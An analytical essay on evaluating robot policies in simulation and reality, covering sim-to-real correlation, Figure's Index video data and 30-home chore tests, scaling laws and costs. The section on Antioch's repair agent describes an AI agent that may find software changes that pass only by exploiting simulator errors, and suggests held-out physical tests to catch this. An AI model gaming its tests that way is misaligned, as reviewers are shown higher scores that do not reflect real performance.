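NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, published in July 2026, describes the company's *RoboLab* benchmark, a set of 120 tabletop tasks that any robot can attempt. RoboLab gives partial credit, measures how smoothly and quickly the arm moves, and logs events such as dropped objects. This catches failures that a pass-or-fail score would miss, such as a trial in which a policy put all the plastic bottles in the bin, as instructed, but then put in an orange too.

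The method also varies many conditions at once and estimates which matter most. *RoboLab* (2026), the accompanying paper, reports that moving the wrist camera from its usual position strongly affected success. A warehouse operator could use that result by checking the camera mount every morning.

The paper ranks four policies in the same order as RoboArena, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.68. That isn't very worrying, because RoboArena's ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, like chess ratings, and needn't rise linearly with success rates. The matching order isn't strong evidence, though, since a random ordering of four policies would match 1 time in 24.

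NVIDIA calculates that raising the number of trials from 70 to 1,030 narrows the likely range around a measured success rate of 90% from 15.4 percentage points wide to 3.8. In simulation, that range accounts only for chance variation between trials. Errors in the simulated friction or lighting could still make the estimate of real performance wrong, even after a million trials.

Together, these studies are good evidence that simulation can rank general-purpose policies at simple tabletop tasks. All four use the same leaderboard and test many of the same policies, especially Physical Intelligence's, so they are less independent than they look. In *MolmoSpaces*, the correlations were less certain for opening and closing things than for picking them up, partly because there were fewer real trials to compare with. Jain and colleagues write that their simulated tests leave out soft objects and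 complicated contact, and don't entirely replace real tests.

### Similar versions and unsafe behaviour

A company usually wants to know whether a new version of a policy is better than the last one, and rarely has to choose between a very good policy and a very bad one. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Pearson correlation becomes unstable when policies have similar success rates.

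For example, suppose a simulator's error for each policy has a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between simulated and real success rates will be about 0.97 if the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, but about 0.51 if that standard deviation is only 3 points. If two versions of a policy differ by 3 points in reality, and the simulator's errors for them are unrelated, it will rank them in the wrong order about one time in three. Similar versions probably make similar movements, so the errors will partly cancel out and the ranking will be more accurate. But a correlation of 0.98 across very different policies doesn't show that a simulator can reliably rank similar ones.

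Dangerous behaviour is harder to predict than success. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, compared three policies in simulation and reality. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for rates of safety violations. The kinds of accident were similar, however. One policy opened a drawer only after knocking an object over, both in simulation and on the real robot. So simulation could help engineers identify what may go wrong, but it isn't a reliable way to estimate how often accidents will happen.

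This matters for Antioch because its customers especially want to test rare and expensive failures. A simulator may be reliable for predicting which policy packs more boxes but very unreliable for predicting which one bursts more cartons.

### What Ring reported

The best public evidence for Antioch's own simulator is a statement by Ring's Jason Mitura when Antioch announced the round in September. According to SiliconANGLE, he said that Antioch's simulations "have closely matched our physical test results", including in scenarios that Ring had withheld from calibration.

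Holding scenarios out is good practice, and Ring has its own physical tests to compare with. But Mitura doesn't name the product or say what Ring measured, which could have been how often a doorbell detects a visitor, how often it raises a false alarm, how far away it can recognise a parcel, or how much the simulated pictures look like real ones. He also doesn't say how many scenarios there were, how large the remaining differences were, or how the held-out scenarios differed from the others. A close match would be unremarkable if Ring calibrated with visitors at two and four metres and held out three metres, but impressive if it calibrated in daylight and held out rain at night.

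Even a very impressive result with doorbell cameras would apply only partly to robot arms. A doorbell camera doesn't affect what happens in front of it, so if a slightly wrong simulated picture causes it to miss one visitor, the next still arrives as before. But a packing arm's errors build on one another, so a slight difference between simulation and reality can grow until the arm knocks the carton over.

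However, Ring's result is relevant to the arm's cameras, and Jain and colleagues found that simulated pictures did more harm than simulated movement. If Antioch's models of lenses and image sensors are as good as Mitura suggests, they would remove an important source of error from tests with rigid objects, but they would do little for tests with cardboard flaps.

Nebius describes a customer that makes a four-legged robot for surveying warehouses. This robot is closer to a packing arm, though it doesn't pick anything up either. Nebius reports that Antioch cut the time to get results from weeks to hours and improved accuracy, but it doesn't compare the simulated results with physical tests.

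### Adding simulated trials to real ones

An engineer who doesn't fully trust her simulator can still use it to learn more from her real tests. She runs 100 real trials and repeats each one in simulation, with the same item in the same place. Then she runs many more simulated trials of other scenarios.

Suppose the arm succeeds in 50 of the 100 real trials and 54 of their simulated copies, but in only 49% of 20,000 other simulated trials. The hundred scenarios she happened to choose were probably a little easier than usual, so she should lower her estimate. The formula is

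estimate = *R̄* − β(*S̄* − *S̄*ₐₗₗ)

where *R̄* is the real success rate, *S̄* is the simulated rate in the same scenarios and *S̄*ₐₗₗ is the simulated rate in the others. The number β says how far to trust the simulator, and with a correlation of 0.8 between real and simulated outcomes it is also about 0.8. The estimate is 50 − 0.8 × (54 − 49), or 46%. If the simulator is too optimistic by the same amount everywhere, that error disappears in the subtraction.

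Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, worked out how much this helps. With *n* real trials and *k* extra simulated ones, the variance of the best estimate is

(σ²/*n*) × (1 − ρ² × *k*/(*k* + *n*))

where σ² is the variance of a single real trial and ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes of the same trial. When *k* is very large, the variance falls by the factor 1 − ρ².

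For a policy that succeeds half the time, σ² is 0.25, so 100 real trials alone give a standard error of √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. If ρ is 0.8, the factor is 0.36 and the standard error falls to 3 points. The engineer would need about 278 real trials (100/0.36) to get the same precision without simulation.

| ρ | Standard error with 100 real trials | Equivalent number of real trials |
|---|---|---|
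| 0 | 5.0 points | 100 |
| 0.3 | 4.8 points | 110 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 points | 156 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 points | 278 |
| 0.95 | 1.6 points | 1,026 |

She can get most of the benefit without running very many simulated trials. When ρ is 0.8, 1,000 extra simulated trials make her 100 real trials as informative as 239 real trials alone, and 10,000 make them as informative as 273.

The leaderboard studies correlate the average scores of several policies, whereas ρ in this formula is the correlation between single trials of one policy. If every policy had the same success rate in simulation as in reality but failed in unrelated trials, the correlation across policies would be 1 and ρ would be 0. The engineer could then rank her policies perfectly in simulation, but the estimate from her 100 real trials wouldn't become any more precise. For a policy that succeeds half the time in both worlds, a ρ of 0.8 means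 that simulation and reality agree in 90% of trials, which is hard to achieve.

It may even be impossible, because a real robot doesn't always do the same thing twice. Suppose the arm succeeds 80% of the time in half of the scenarios and 20% of the time in the rest. A perfect simulator that runs each scenario once would have a ρ of only 0.36, because chance affects both the simulated and the real results. If the engineer runs each scenario many times in simulation and averages the results, ρ rises to 0.6, the highest any simulator could reach.

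*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) reports ρ for a real arm. The researchers used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, made a digital model of each from a photograph, and averaged 20 simulated trials for each starting position. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested on other objects, ρ was 0.72, and adding simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For a version of π0 that put objects in a box, ρ was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. The formula would suggest reductions of about a half and a third, but the researchers used a more cautious method that guarantees valid error margins even with few trials.

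They then left out one of π0's four starting positions, the hardest in simulation and in reality. The correlation fell from 0.59 to −0.05, and simulation no longer saved any trials. Evidently the simulator could predict that this position would be difficult, but not which objects would cause trouble in the other three.

Luo and colleagues' results vary even more. For self-driving cars at intersections, they compared the closest distance to another vehicle in real drives and in simulated reconstructions of the same drives. The correlation was 0.995, and 138 paired drives were as informative as 807 real drives alone. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07, and adding simulation to 200 real trials provided almost no extra information. A learned correction raised the correlation to 0.62, so about 145 real trials combined with simulation would have been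 as informative as 200 real trials alone.

An engineer therefore has to measure ρ for her own task before she can count on saving anything. The method also estimates only averages. If one carton in 10,000 bursts, 100 real trials will almost certainly include no bursts, so she can't use them to check whether the simulated bursts are realistic.

### Tuning a policy to the simulator's errors

Most of the policies in the leaderboard studies learned mainly from real data, and nobody had spent months improving their scores in the simulator used to test them. A company that tests every change in simulation will spend months doing this, which may make its simulator less reliable at predicting real performance.

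Suppose an engineer tries 20 changes to her packing policy, none of which affects the real robot's success rate, and the simulator's error for each change has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On average, the best of the 20 will seem to improve the success rate by 5.6 points, and the best of 1,000 would seem to improve it by 9.7. Running more simulated trials won't correct this, because that version does pack more boxes in the simulator. Perhaps it presses an item against a flap that is too stiff there.

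Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this simulation optimisation bias and warn that the resulting behaviour can damage the robot. They used domain randomisation and estimated the bias to decide when to stop training. Randomisation helps with errors the engineer has thought of, such as the wrong friction, but not with things missing from the simulator, such as damp cardboard.

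In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies in neural networks that predict a robot's movements, then tested them in a conventional physics simulator that stood in for the real robot. Policies trained in one group of these networks fell in at most 0.2% of training episodes but fell every time in the physics simulator. The networks had learned from recordings in which the robot never fell, so they almost never predicted a fall, however badly the policy walked.

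More accurate predictions didn't solve the problem. Singh adjusted a working network in 18 ways using data from the physics simulator. All 18 versions predicted the robot's next movements better than the original, but 13 produced policies that failed. He also took a policy known to walk well and ran it in each network, which ranked the networks much more accurately than prediction error did. All of the networks came from the same original, so this check may work less well elsewhere. Still, a company in Antioch's position could easily add it to calibration by running a policy with a known real success rate in the new simulator, as well as replaying recorded movements.

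### Antioch's repair agent

Antioch has automated much of the cycle of changing and retesting a robot's software. According to Nebius, when a simulated test fails, an AI agent studies the recorded data, proposes changes to the software and tests them in many simulations at once. The agent validates the change before a human engineer reviews it. Nebius doesn't mention a physical test in this cycle, though customers may well do their own before they install anything.

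The agent saves a lot of work and is probably quite safe for fixing ordinary programming errors. If the arm stops because two parts of its software disagree about units, the fix will work in any simulator. The risk is greater when the agent adjusts how the arm grips or pushes. The agent can try far more changes in a night than an engineer could in a month, so it is more likely to find one that works only because of an error in the simulator. The engineer who reviews the change will see a higher score and perhaps a plausible explanation, but neither would reveal that error.

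Researchers who build similar agents usually run programs on the real robot during development. In *SimEX* (2026), an agent writes robot programs in simulation and then adapts them in a few physical trials. It uses each trial to suggest repairs, which it screens in simulation. In *PyRUA-Dex* (2026), the real robot runs the program after every round of improvement, and any differences from the simulation are used to correct the simulator's physics or rules before the next round. These corrections make it much harder for a program to keep exploiting the same simulator error.

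The results so far are encouraging but come from small tests. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of such agents, notes that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the robot. For one system where they did, 8 of the 10 tasks solved in simulation also succeeded in reality. With only ten tasks, the true share could be as low as 44%. In another system, an agent learned from physical results labelled by people, and over four versions the robot's success at inserting parts rose from 2 of 21 attempts to 17 of 21.

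An Antioch customer could protect herself by testing the agent's best one or two changes on a real arm, in scenarios the agent has never received. The scenarios have to be new each time, because if the agent gets the results and tries again on the same ones, it will gradually tune the policy to those too. A trial used to correct the simulator also can't serve as an independent check of it.

The smaller the drop in success rate she wants to catch, the more trials she needs. If the old version packs 90% of boxes and the new one only 50%, twenty trials of each will nearly always be enough. She needs about 680 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 85%. At thirty seconds a trial, one arm would take about 11 hours to run both sets.

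Pairing these trials with simulated ones could reduce the number needed to about 250 of each if ρ is 0.8. Pairing is also safer than relying on simulation alone. If the new version exploits an error in the simulator, it will fail real trials that it passes in simulation, which will lower ρ and widen the error margin. The engineer will save less time than she hoped, but her estimate will still be right on average.

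## The opposite approach: large-scale recordings of people and robots

Through its app, Index, Figure pays people to film real housework or paid work from their own point of view. Anyone can contribute, and people can also book a contributor to come and do their chores. Figure ran the app in secret for four months before launching it publicly in late August 2026, according to *Figure正式发布Index* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西).

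Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that by then, contributors in 108 countries had uploaded more than 16 million videos and earned $15 million, a little under a dollar per video. The app was receiving 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. But an hour of raw video is probably much less useful to a robot than an hour recorded by a robot.

Figure also promised to spend over $1 billion on "data and compute" in the following 12 months. That sum includes the computers that process the videos and train the models. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* and in his article on Antioch, describes it as a billion dollars for paying strangers to film chores, which overstates the data share, perhaps by a lot. Figure doesn't say how it will divide the money. The $15 million paid by August is 1.5% of it, and Figure has since signed a computing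 contract worth several times the promised $1 billion.

The collection has grown quickly. The September figures below come from the same article by Koetsier, and the November figures come from *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (Koetsier, 2026), which covers a company meeting.

| Index | August 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 16 million | Not given | 37.5 million |
| Countries | 108 | Not given | 112 |
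| People taking part each week | 44,000 | 115,000 | 210,000 |
| Video received per second | 30 minutes | 35 minutes | 81 minutes |

*A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) gives a lower count of more than 90,000 weekly contributors in early October. Figure said in August that vendors had failed to meet its standards, but in November it was using 51 outside producers, which together produced less data than Figure did.

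### Turning uploads into training data

People who are paid per video have an incentive to film the same scene repeatedly, so Figure puts every upload through five stages: filtering, fraud review, deduplication, rebalancing and annotation.

Automatic filters first check the technical and visual quality of a video and whether its content makes sense. Analysts then audit samples of each user's work for deliberate attempts to fool the filters. To find near-duplicates, a neural network turns each segment of video into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar segments get similar lists. A common measure of the similarity between two embeddings *u* and *v* is

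*u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Figure discards a new segment if it is too similar to one already in the collection. This threshold is hard to set. If it is too strict, Figure throws away the small variations that a robot needs, such as the same carton with a stiffer flap. If it is too loose, the collection fills up with sinks.

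The rebalancing stage uses quotas for each task and groups of similar embeddings to keep common chores from crowding out rare ones. Finally, Figure adds written descriptions at several levels of detail.

Figure says that every 1,000 hours of Index contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 different objects and 116 different places. That is a new place about every nine hours, which a company recording with its own robots would struggle to match. Multiplying these counts by the size of the collection would overstate its variety, because the second thousand hours will repeat many of the tasks in the first. Figure also doesn't say what share of the uploads passes all five stages.

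### How a robot learns from a person's movements

A video of a person provides observations but no actions that a robot could carry out, so the developer has to infer those actions from the footage.

This is easiest for walking. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a model that learned to find its way around homes using only first-person video of people. It could then respond to commands such as "go to the fridge". The model outputs a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning speed. The same three numbers describe a person's walk, and a program can estimate them from how the view shifts between video frames. If a person moves 40 cm forward and turns 10 degrees in half a second, the robot should go forward at 0.8 m/s and turn at 20 degrees per second. Another part of the robot's software turns these speeds into steps, so its legs don't have to match a person's. Figure gives no success rate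 for this experiment.

Hands are harder. One approach is to estimate the positions of the person's fingertips in each frame, *h*₁ to *h*₅, and look for the joint angles *q* that bring the robot's fingertips *x*ᵢ(*q*) as close to them as possible, by minimising

Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ(*q*) − *h*ᵢ‖²

This can work reasonably well for a robot hand with five fingers. The packing arm has only two, so an engineer would have to match them to the thumb and forefinger and give up every grip that uses the palm. The estimates are also imprecise. If a hand is 50 cm from the camera and the program's estimate of that distance is off by 2%, the robot's target is off by 1 cm, which is enough to miss the edge of a cardboard flap. The video also doesn't show how hard the person is pressing, which is Brooks's main objection to training on video.

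Physical Intelligence calls the difference between people and robots a domain gap and says researchers have tried to close it by masking out parts of the picture, using generative models to repaint human hands as robot hands, and building robots that are more like people. The company thinks these methods tend to improve transfer but reduce generality. Figure has in effect chosen to build robots that are more like people, since a humanoid's cameras are at about human eye level and its joints bend in similar ways.

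Physical Intelligence fine-tuned π0.5 on human and robot recordings together, without adding anything to help the model match one to the other. The human videos began to help as the model's robot data became more varied, which suggests that human video is most useful to a company that already has a lot of robot data.

Pretraining on video makes it less important for the robot's hands to match a person's exactly. A model can learn from video where people reach and what a towel does when someone lifts it by a corner, then learn from a smaller set of robot recordings how to produce the same effect with the robot's own joints. *Project Go-Big* used only video, but Figure trained its later chore policies on both, in that order.

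A hand-held recording device avoids much of the guesswork if it has the same kind of gripper as the robot, because nobody needs to translate finger movements into gripper movements. People used a hand-held device to record over 10,000 hours of household tasks for *RDT2*, a model intended to control different robot arms without retraining. By Levine's reasoning, however, both this device and Index are sporks, even though they record real events.

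Figure also relies on simulation. Its *Helix* reports that the fast control network in the first Helix model had a visual component pretrained entirely in simulation. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a balance controller trained entirely in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of human motion mapped onto the robot's joints. Simulation has its best record in balance and walking, so Figure's disagreement with Antioch is mostly about how to train robots to use their hands and work in unfamiliar rooms.

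### Chores in 30 rented homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure's founder and chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent its robot to work in them "without any new training". Adcock (2026) posted four hours of video and linked to Figure's write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技, describes the write-up in detail in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, as does Park (2026) in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers.

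Helix 2.5 is the model that controls Figure 03, Figure's current humanoid. Figure initialized it with random weights and pretrained it on Index alone. It then used recordings made in other places to adapt the model into three separate policies, one for each chore. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes. It also checked, first with an AI model and then by hand, that the toys, towels and bedding in the test didn't appear in the chore recordings. Zero-shot here therefore means that the homes and objects were new, although the policies had been trained on the same chores.

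Each chore had strict conditions and a time limit:

- Living room: put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with one minute allowed per toy.
- Towels: fold four towels and put them in a basket, with three minutes per towel.
- Bed: bring two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet to the head of the bed and spread the duvet flat, with one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

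Before every trial, people threw the toys around, dropped the towels in a heap and messed up the bed, with no fixed arrangement. Figure gave no partial credit, so a robot failed if it folded all four towels but left one out of the basket. It also failed if a person had to step in for safety. For each chore, Figure used a single version of the policy in all 30 homes and did not choose that version using the test results. The scoring was blind, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese outlet ifanr (爱范儿).

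Figure ran the same test on a model that had the same design and learned from the same chore recordings but was not pretrained.

| Chore | Without pretraining | With Index pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

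Figure's text puts the comparison model at 9%, but Park points out that the counts in Figure's chart come to 8.3%. The robot had some successes in all 30 homes, according to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication GeekPark (极客公园).

If the 420 trials were independent, the usual 95% margin on the 56% would be

1.96 × √(0.564 × 0.436 / 420)

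or about 5 percentage points either way. They aren't independent, because all the trials in one home share its lighting, its floors and the height of its bed. If the robot can't get round one side of a bed that stands against the wall, it will fail to make that bed every time. With an average of *m* trials per home and a correlation of κ between them, the variance is larger by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)κ. Here *m* is 14. If κ is 0.1, the factor is 2.3 and the margin grows to 7 points. If κ is 0.3, it is more than 10 points.

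Index pretraining clearly made these policies much better, since their lead over the comparison model is too large for any such correction to erase. Even if every trial in a home had to end the same way, leaving Figure with only 30 independent results for each model, the 48-point difference would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

The choice of homes is a weaker point. Figure chose them all from one prosperous region, and GeekPark's reporter thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. The success rate in ordinary households could lie well outside any margin of error calculated from these trials.

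### How much of the jump comes from the scoring

The score rises from 8% to 56%, nearly sevenfold, partly because each trial is a long series of steps. Suppose each toy has the same chance *p* of reaching the basket, independently of the others. The probability that the robot tidies a room of 14 toys is then *p*¹⁴. A success rate of 5% corresponds to a *p* of about 81%, and 40% to about 94%. By the same reasoning, pretraining raised the success rate for a single towel from about 54% to 89%.

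These are still large improvements, since failures per toy fell by two-thirds. But Figure's headline would have been much less dramatic if it had scored each toy separately. Strict scoring suits a household robot, because a customer who has to pick up the last three toys still has to do part of the chore. It also makes the result hard to compare with other studies. MolmoBot's 79% on new objects in new rooms came from moving one object per trial with an arm, which is far easier than clearing a room on two legs.

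No single chore made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data, which Figure presents as a sign that the model learned something general. That is fair up to a point, but at the August rate of 43,200 hours a day, 1.90% would still be about 820 hours of bed-making every day before filtering. The model may have learned broadly useful habits, or it may just have had more examples of people making beds than any robotics laboratory has ever recorded. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, though including a fourth chore that Figure had removed from Index altogether would have helped.

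The choice of comparison model matters more for the argument with Antioch. The test compared Index only with a model that had no pretraining. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model, a network already trained on pictures and text, and a comparison model that started from one would probably have done better than 8%. Testing what the two companies disagree about would have required a comparison model pretrained on simulated chores, perhaps a few thousand hours of them, so the result isn't evidence for either side.

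Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy that had learned the same task from recordings made in the place where it worked. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much task data, in homes it had never entered. Figure describes this as half the cost of teaching a behaviour and thirty times the range of places. Co-training with simulated data provides the same kind of saving, so the result is relevant to Mellsop's idea of sample efficiency. However, the two policies come from different generations of Figure's software, so Index may not account for all of the improvement.

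### Generalisation without reliability

Two competitors publicly criticised the result within days, which GeekPark describes as unusual in the industry. Tony Zhao, who helped create the widely used ALOHA teleoperation system and now runs the household robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robot still failed almost half the time. He wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability.

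Sunday has reported that its model, ACT-2, succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts at folding clothes, or 99.1%. GeekPark warns that one attempt meant one garment, whereas Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row. At Sunday's reported rate, a robot would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time, still far above 62%. The robots and the items also differed, so this doesn't prove that Sunday has the better model, but Zhao is right that other developers are reaching much higher reliability on a narrower task.

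A robot would have to fail on fewer than one toy in 1,300 to tidy 99% of rooms that each contain 14 toys. Figure's robot fails on about one in 16. Speed is a smaller problem. In Figure's video, the robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes over four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). It also missed a toy, changed its angle and tried again.

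Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon who is now developing humanoids, went further. He praised Figure for publishing its success rates but said they proved that imitation learning doesn't generalise, since a system that generalises should work in a new place every time. That definition is too strict, because it would also mean that a robot that failed once in its own laboratory hadn't learned the task there. The comparison with the 8% model shows that something useful carried over to the new homes. Ensslen may still be right that imitation alone won't make a robot dependable, and the robots in Shi and colleagues' study improved a great deal when they practised by trial and error after imitating.

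### The price of halving an error

Figure's answer to its critics is to collect more. Whether that will work depends on how fast errors fall as data grows. Researchers have found that the errors of language models follow a fairly regular curve, called a scaling law, which usually has the form of a power law:

*E* = *k* × *D*^(−*b*)

Here *E* is the error, *D* is the amount of data, and *k* and *b* are constants fitted to experiments. Halving the error takes 2^(1/*b*) times as much data, or about 10 times as much if *b* is 0.3. Halving it again takes about 100 times the original amount, and a third halving takes about 1,000 times. For the block-pushing robot that Wei and colleagues studied, halving the squared error would have taken about 3.3 times the real data or 11 times the simulated data.

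Some scaling laws include a constant for error that no amount of data removes. For robots trained on video of people, part of that error may come from the lack of touch data, which more video would not supply.

To look for such a law, Figure trained four models of the same size on portions of Index. Each portion contained the previous one and was twice as large, so the largest had eight times as much data as the smallest. The chore recordings stayed the same. Figure then measured how accurately each policy predicted the robot's next movement, and the error fell smoothly with every doubling. Before training the fourth model, Figure predicted its error from the first three results. The prediction was off by 0.54% of the total change in error between the smallest and largest portions. Figure calls this pattern the first scaling law for transfer from people to a humanoid robot.

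This is good evidence that Index hadn't run out of useful material by the fourth portion, but the range is short, and the prediction reached only one doubling beyond the data used to make it. Neither Tencent's article nor GeekPark's gives the exponent *b*, which determines how much more data further progress will take. If *b* were 0.3, eight times the data would have cut the error by 46%. If it were 0.1, the same increase would have cut the error by only 19%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times the data.

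Figure predicted the error in the next movement on recorded data, which is narrower than Koetsier's claim that the company can now predict how much better its robots will get before it pays for more computing. The number of beds a robot makes may rise much faster or much more slowly than that error falls, because small errors build on one another during a long chore. A model can also improve on average while getting no better at the few moments that decide whether a trial succeeds, such as when the fingers close on the corner of a duvet.

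The toys give a rough idea of the cost. Suppose the failure rate per toy followed a power law with a *b* of 0.3, which is not a measured result.

| Pretraining data | Failures per toy | Rooms fully tidied |
|---|---|---|
| As in the test | 6.3% | 40% |
| 10 times as much | 3.2% | 64% |
| 100 times as much | 1.6% | 80% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.8% | 89% |

On these assumptions, an increase like the one from 16 million to 37.5 million videos would raise the share of tidied rooms from 40% to about 49%. Figure says it is on a path to 100 times its August scale, which would raise the share to about 80%. That would be impressive, but the robot would still leave toys on the floor in one room out of five. Figure can also build larger models, record more chores on its robots and let them practise, all of which its scaling experiment deliberately left out. Its prospects are therefore better than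 the table suggests, but data alone looks like an expensive way to reach the reliability that Zhao demands.

### Results from Generalist AI and Physical Intelligence

Generalist AI made this argument before Figure did. When it presented its model GEN-0 in 2025, it showed how performance on later tasks depended on the amount of pretraining data, the size of the model and the computing used, whereas Figure varied only the data. Generalist said that robotics had entered a pretraining era like that of language models. GeekPark reports that Generalist has continued to increase data and model size with GEN-1 and GEN-1.5. Two companies with different methods have now reported smooth improvement with scale, which makes it more likely that the effect is real, although both also need investors to believe in it.

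Physical Intelligence has focused more on the variety of its data. Only about 400 hours of the training data for π0.5 came from mobile robots in real homes. The rest included recordings from other kinds of robots, tasks done in laboratories, spoken instructions from people and captioned pictures from the web. The model could do household tasks in homes that were not in its training data. Figure's app takes in 400 hours of video in less than 15 minutes, so the volume of household recordings can't be the only thing that matters.

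Its newer model, π0.7, learns from both robot and non-robot data, and each example comes with extra information about how the task was done. This may help the model learn from mixed sources without confusing them, much as labelling data as real or simulated helped in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Physical Intelligence reports that a robot using π0.7 folded laundry even though the model had no examples of that robot doing so. This kind of transfer would be more useful to the warehouse operator than a humanoid's skill at making beds, because she could adapt a model that had already packed boxes with other companies' arms, even if her own arm had a different gripper.

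Figure already has a newer model than Helix 2.5, trained on Index data. At the company meeting in November, Adcock told employees that it might be the first sign of general intelligence in a robot, and called it "baby AGI". Koetsier's summary gives no success rates for it. Testing the new model on the same three chores in 30 other homes would show how much the additional videos had helped.

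## What each approach costs, and who can afford it

A warehouse operator who wants a packing arm can pay for physical trials, teleoperation, video of people packing, or simulated trials. Few companies publish what they pay for any of these, so she has to estimate some costs from the prices of their parts.

### The price of a trial or an hour

There seems to be no public price for a complete physical trial, but the vendor Robotics Center lists many of the costs involved. Its *Why Cost Transparency Matters* says robot operators earn $20 to $35 an hour in mid-priced US cities, and employers pay another 30–40% on top of wages. *How Much Does Robot Data Collection Cost in 2026?* says a practised operator records 30 to 60 usable demonstrations an hour. A trial takes similar work, because someone has to empty the box and put everything back. At $25 an hour plus 35%, and 40 trials an hour, labor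 costs 84 cents a trial. *Why Cost Tracking Matters* spreads the price of a $50,000 arm over three years and 40 demonstrations a day, which adds $1.12 a trial. A simple tabletop trial therefore costs roughly $2.

Cameras, fixtures and a safety enclosure add $2,500 to $15,500 per station at Robotics Center's prices. Space can cost far more. If a company builds a fake warehouse for $2 million and runs 100,000 trials in it, the building alone adds $20 to the cost of each trial. The cost of breakages depends on the goods. If one trial in a hundred destroys a $50 item, breakages add an average of 50 cents per trial.

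In China, an hour of teleoperation recordings sold for 500 to 1,000 yuan in July 2026 (about $70 to $140 at seven yuan to the dollar). But insidecm, in *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, argues that the sellers may be losing money. Each robot needs at least one full-time operator. At a busy station run by the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, a day's work produced about 200 recordings of roughly 11 seconds each, or 36 minutes. At that rate, wages and the robot cost 740 to 890 yuan per recorded hour. Across the whole building, robots averaged only 6.6 minutes a day each, which raises the cost to between 3,990 and 4,800 yuan per recorded hour.

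The higher estimate probably overstates the cost for an established site, since the average covers AgiBot's first nine months of operation. insidecm also had to assume that AgiBot's published figures cover everything it recorded. Still, idle robots are evidently a large part of the cost, and a small company with one robot may struggle to keep it busy.

Video of people is much cheaper. Humanoid Guide's *Gig Workforce Emerges to Train Humanoid Robots* reports that the recruiter Micro1 pays about $15 an hour. In Askhoma's *I Spent a Week Recording Myself Doing Chores for Money*, one app paid 55 cents for a five-minute video, or $6.60 an hour, and another offered $25 an hour. The equipment also costs less. Yang (2026), in *AoE*, reports that equipping one person costs over $50,000 for teleoperation, compared with $300 to $800 for a hand-held gripper.

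At $15 an hour, Figure would pay about $237 million a year for video at the pace Index was receiving it in August, and about $640 million a year at November's pace. Figure doesn't publish its hourly rate and may well pay less than $15.

The computing cost of simulated trials is easy to estimate. Ai2's 1.7 million simulated demonstrations took about 6,500 hours of processor time. At an assumed $3 an hour, they cost $19,500, or just over one cent each. The generated videos that Jeon and colleagues used to rank policies work out to about 7 cents each. However, Antioch doesn't publish its prices, and the cost of building and calibrating a simulator isn't public either.

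| What the operator buys | Price | What the price leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A physical trial | About $2 for a simple tabletop task (estimate) | Space, breakages and supervision |
| An hour of teleoperated recordings | $70 to $140 in China, July 2026 | Any loss the seller is making |
| An hour of video of a person | $6.60 to $25, 2026 | Checking, annotation and the robot recordings needed alongside it |
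| A simulated trial | 1 to 7 cents of computing (estimate) | Building and calibrating the simulator |

### When a simulator pays for itself

Let *F* be the fixed cost of building and calibrating the simulator, *p* the cost of a physical trial and *s* the cost of a simulated one. If each simulated trial replaces a physical one, simulation is cheaper once the number of trials exceeds

*N* = *F* / (*p* − *s*)

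Suppose setting up the simulator costs $200,000, about a year's work for an engineer charging $100 an hour. If a physical trial costs $20 and a simulated one costs $0.10, each simulated trial saves $19.90, and the team breaks even after about 10,050 trials. These numbers are illustrative, but 10,050 trials is a plausible total. The engineer who wanted to detect a drop in success from 90% to 85% needed about 1,360 trials for one comparison, and so would break even during the eighth comparison.

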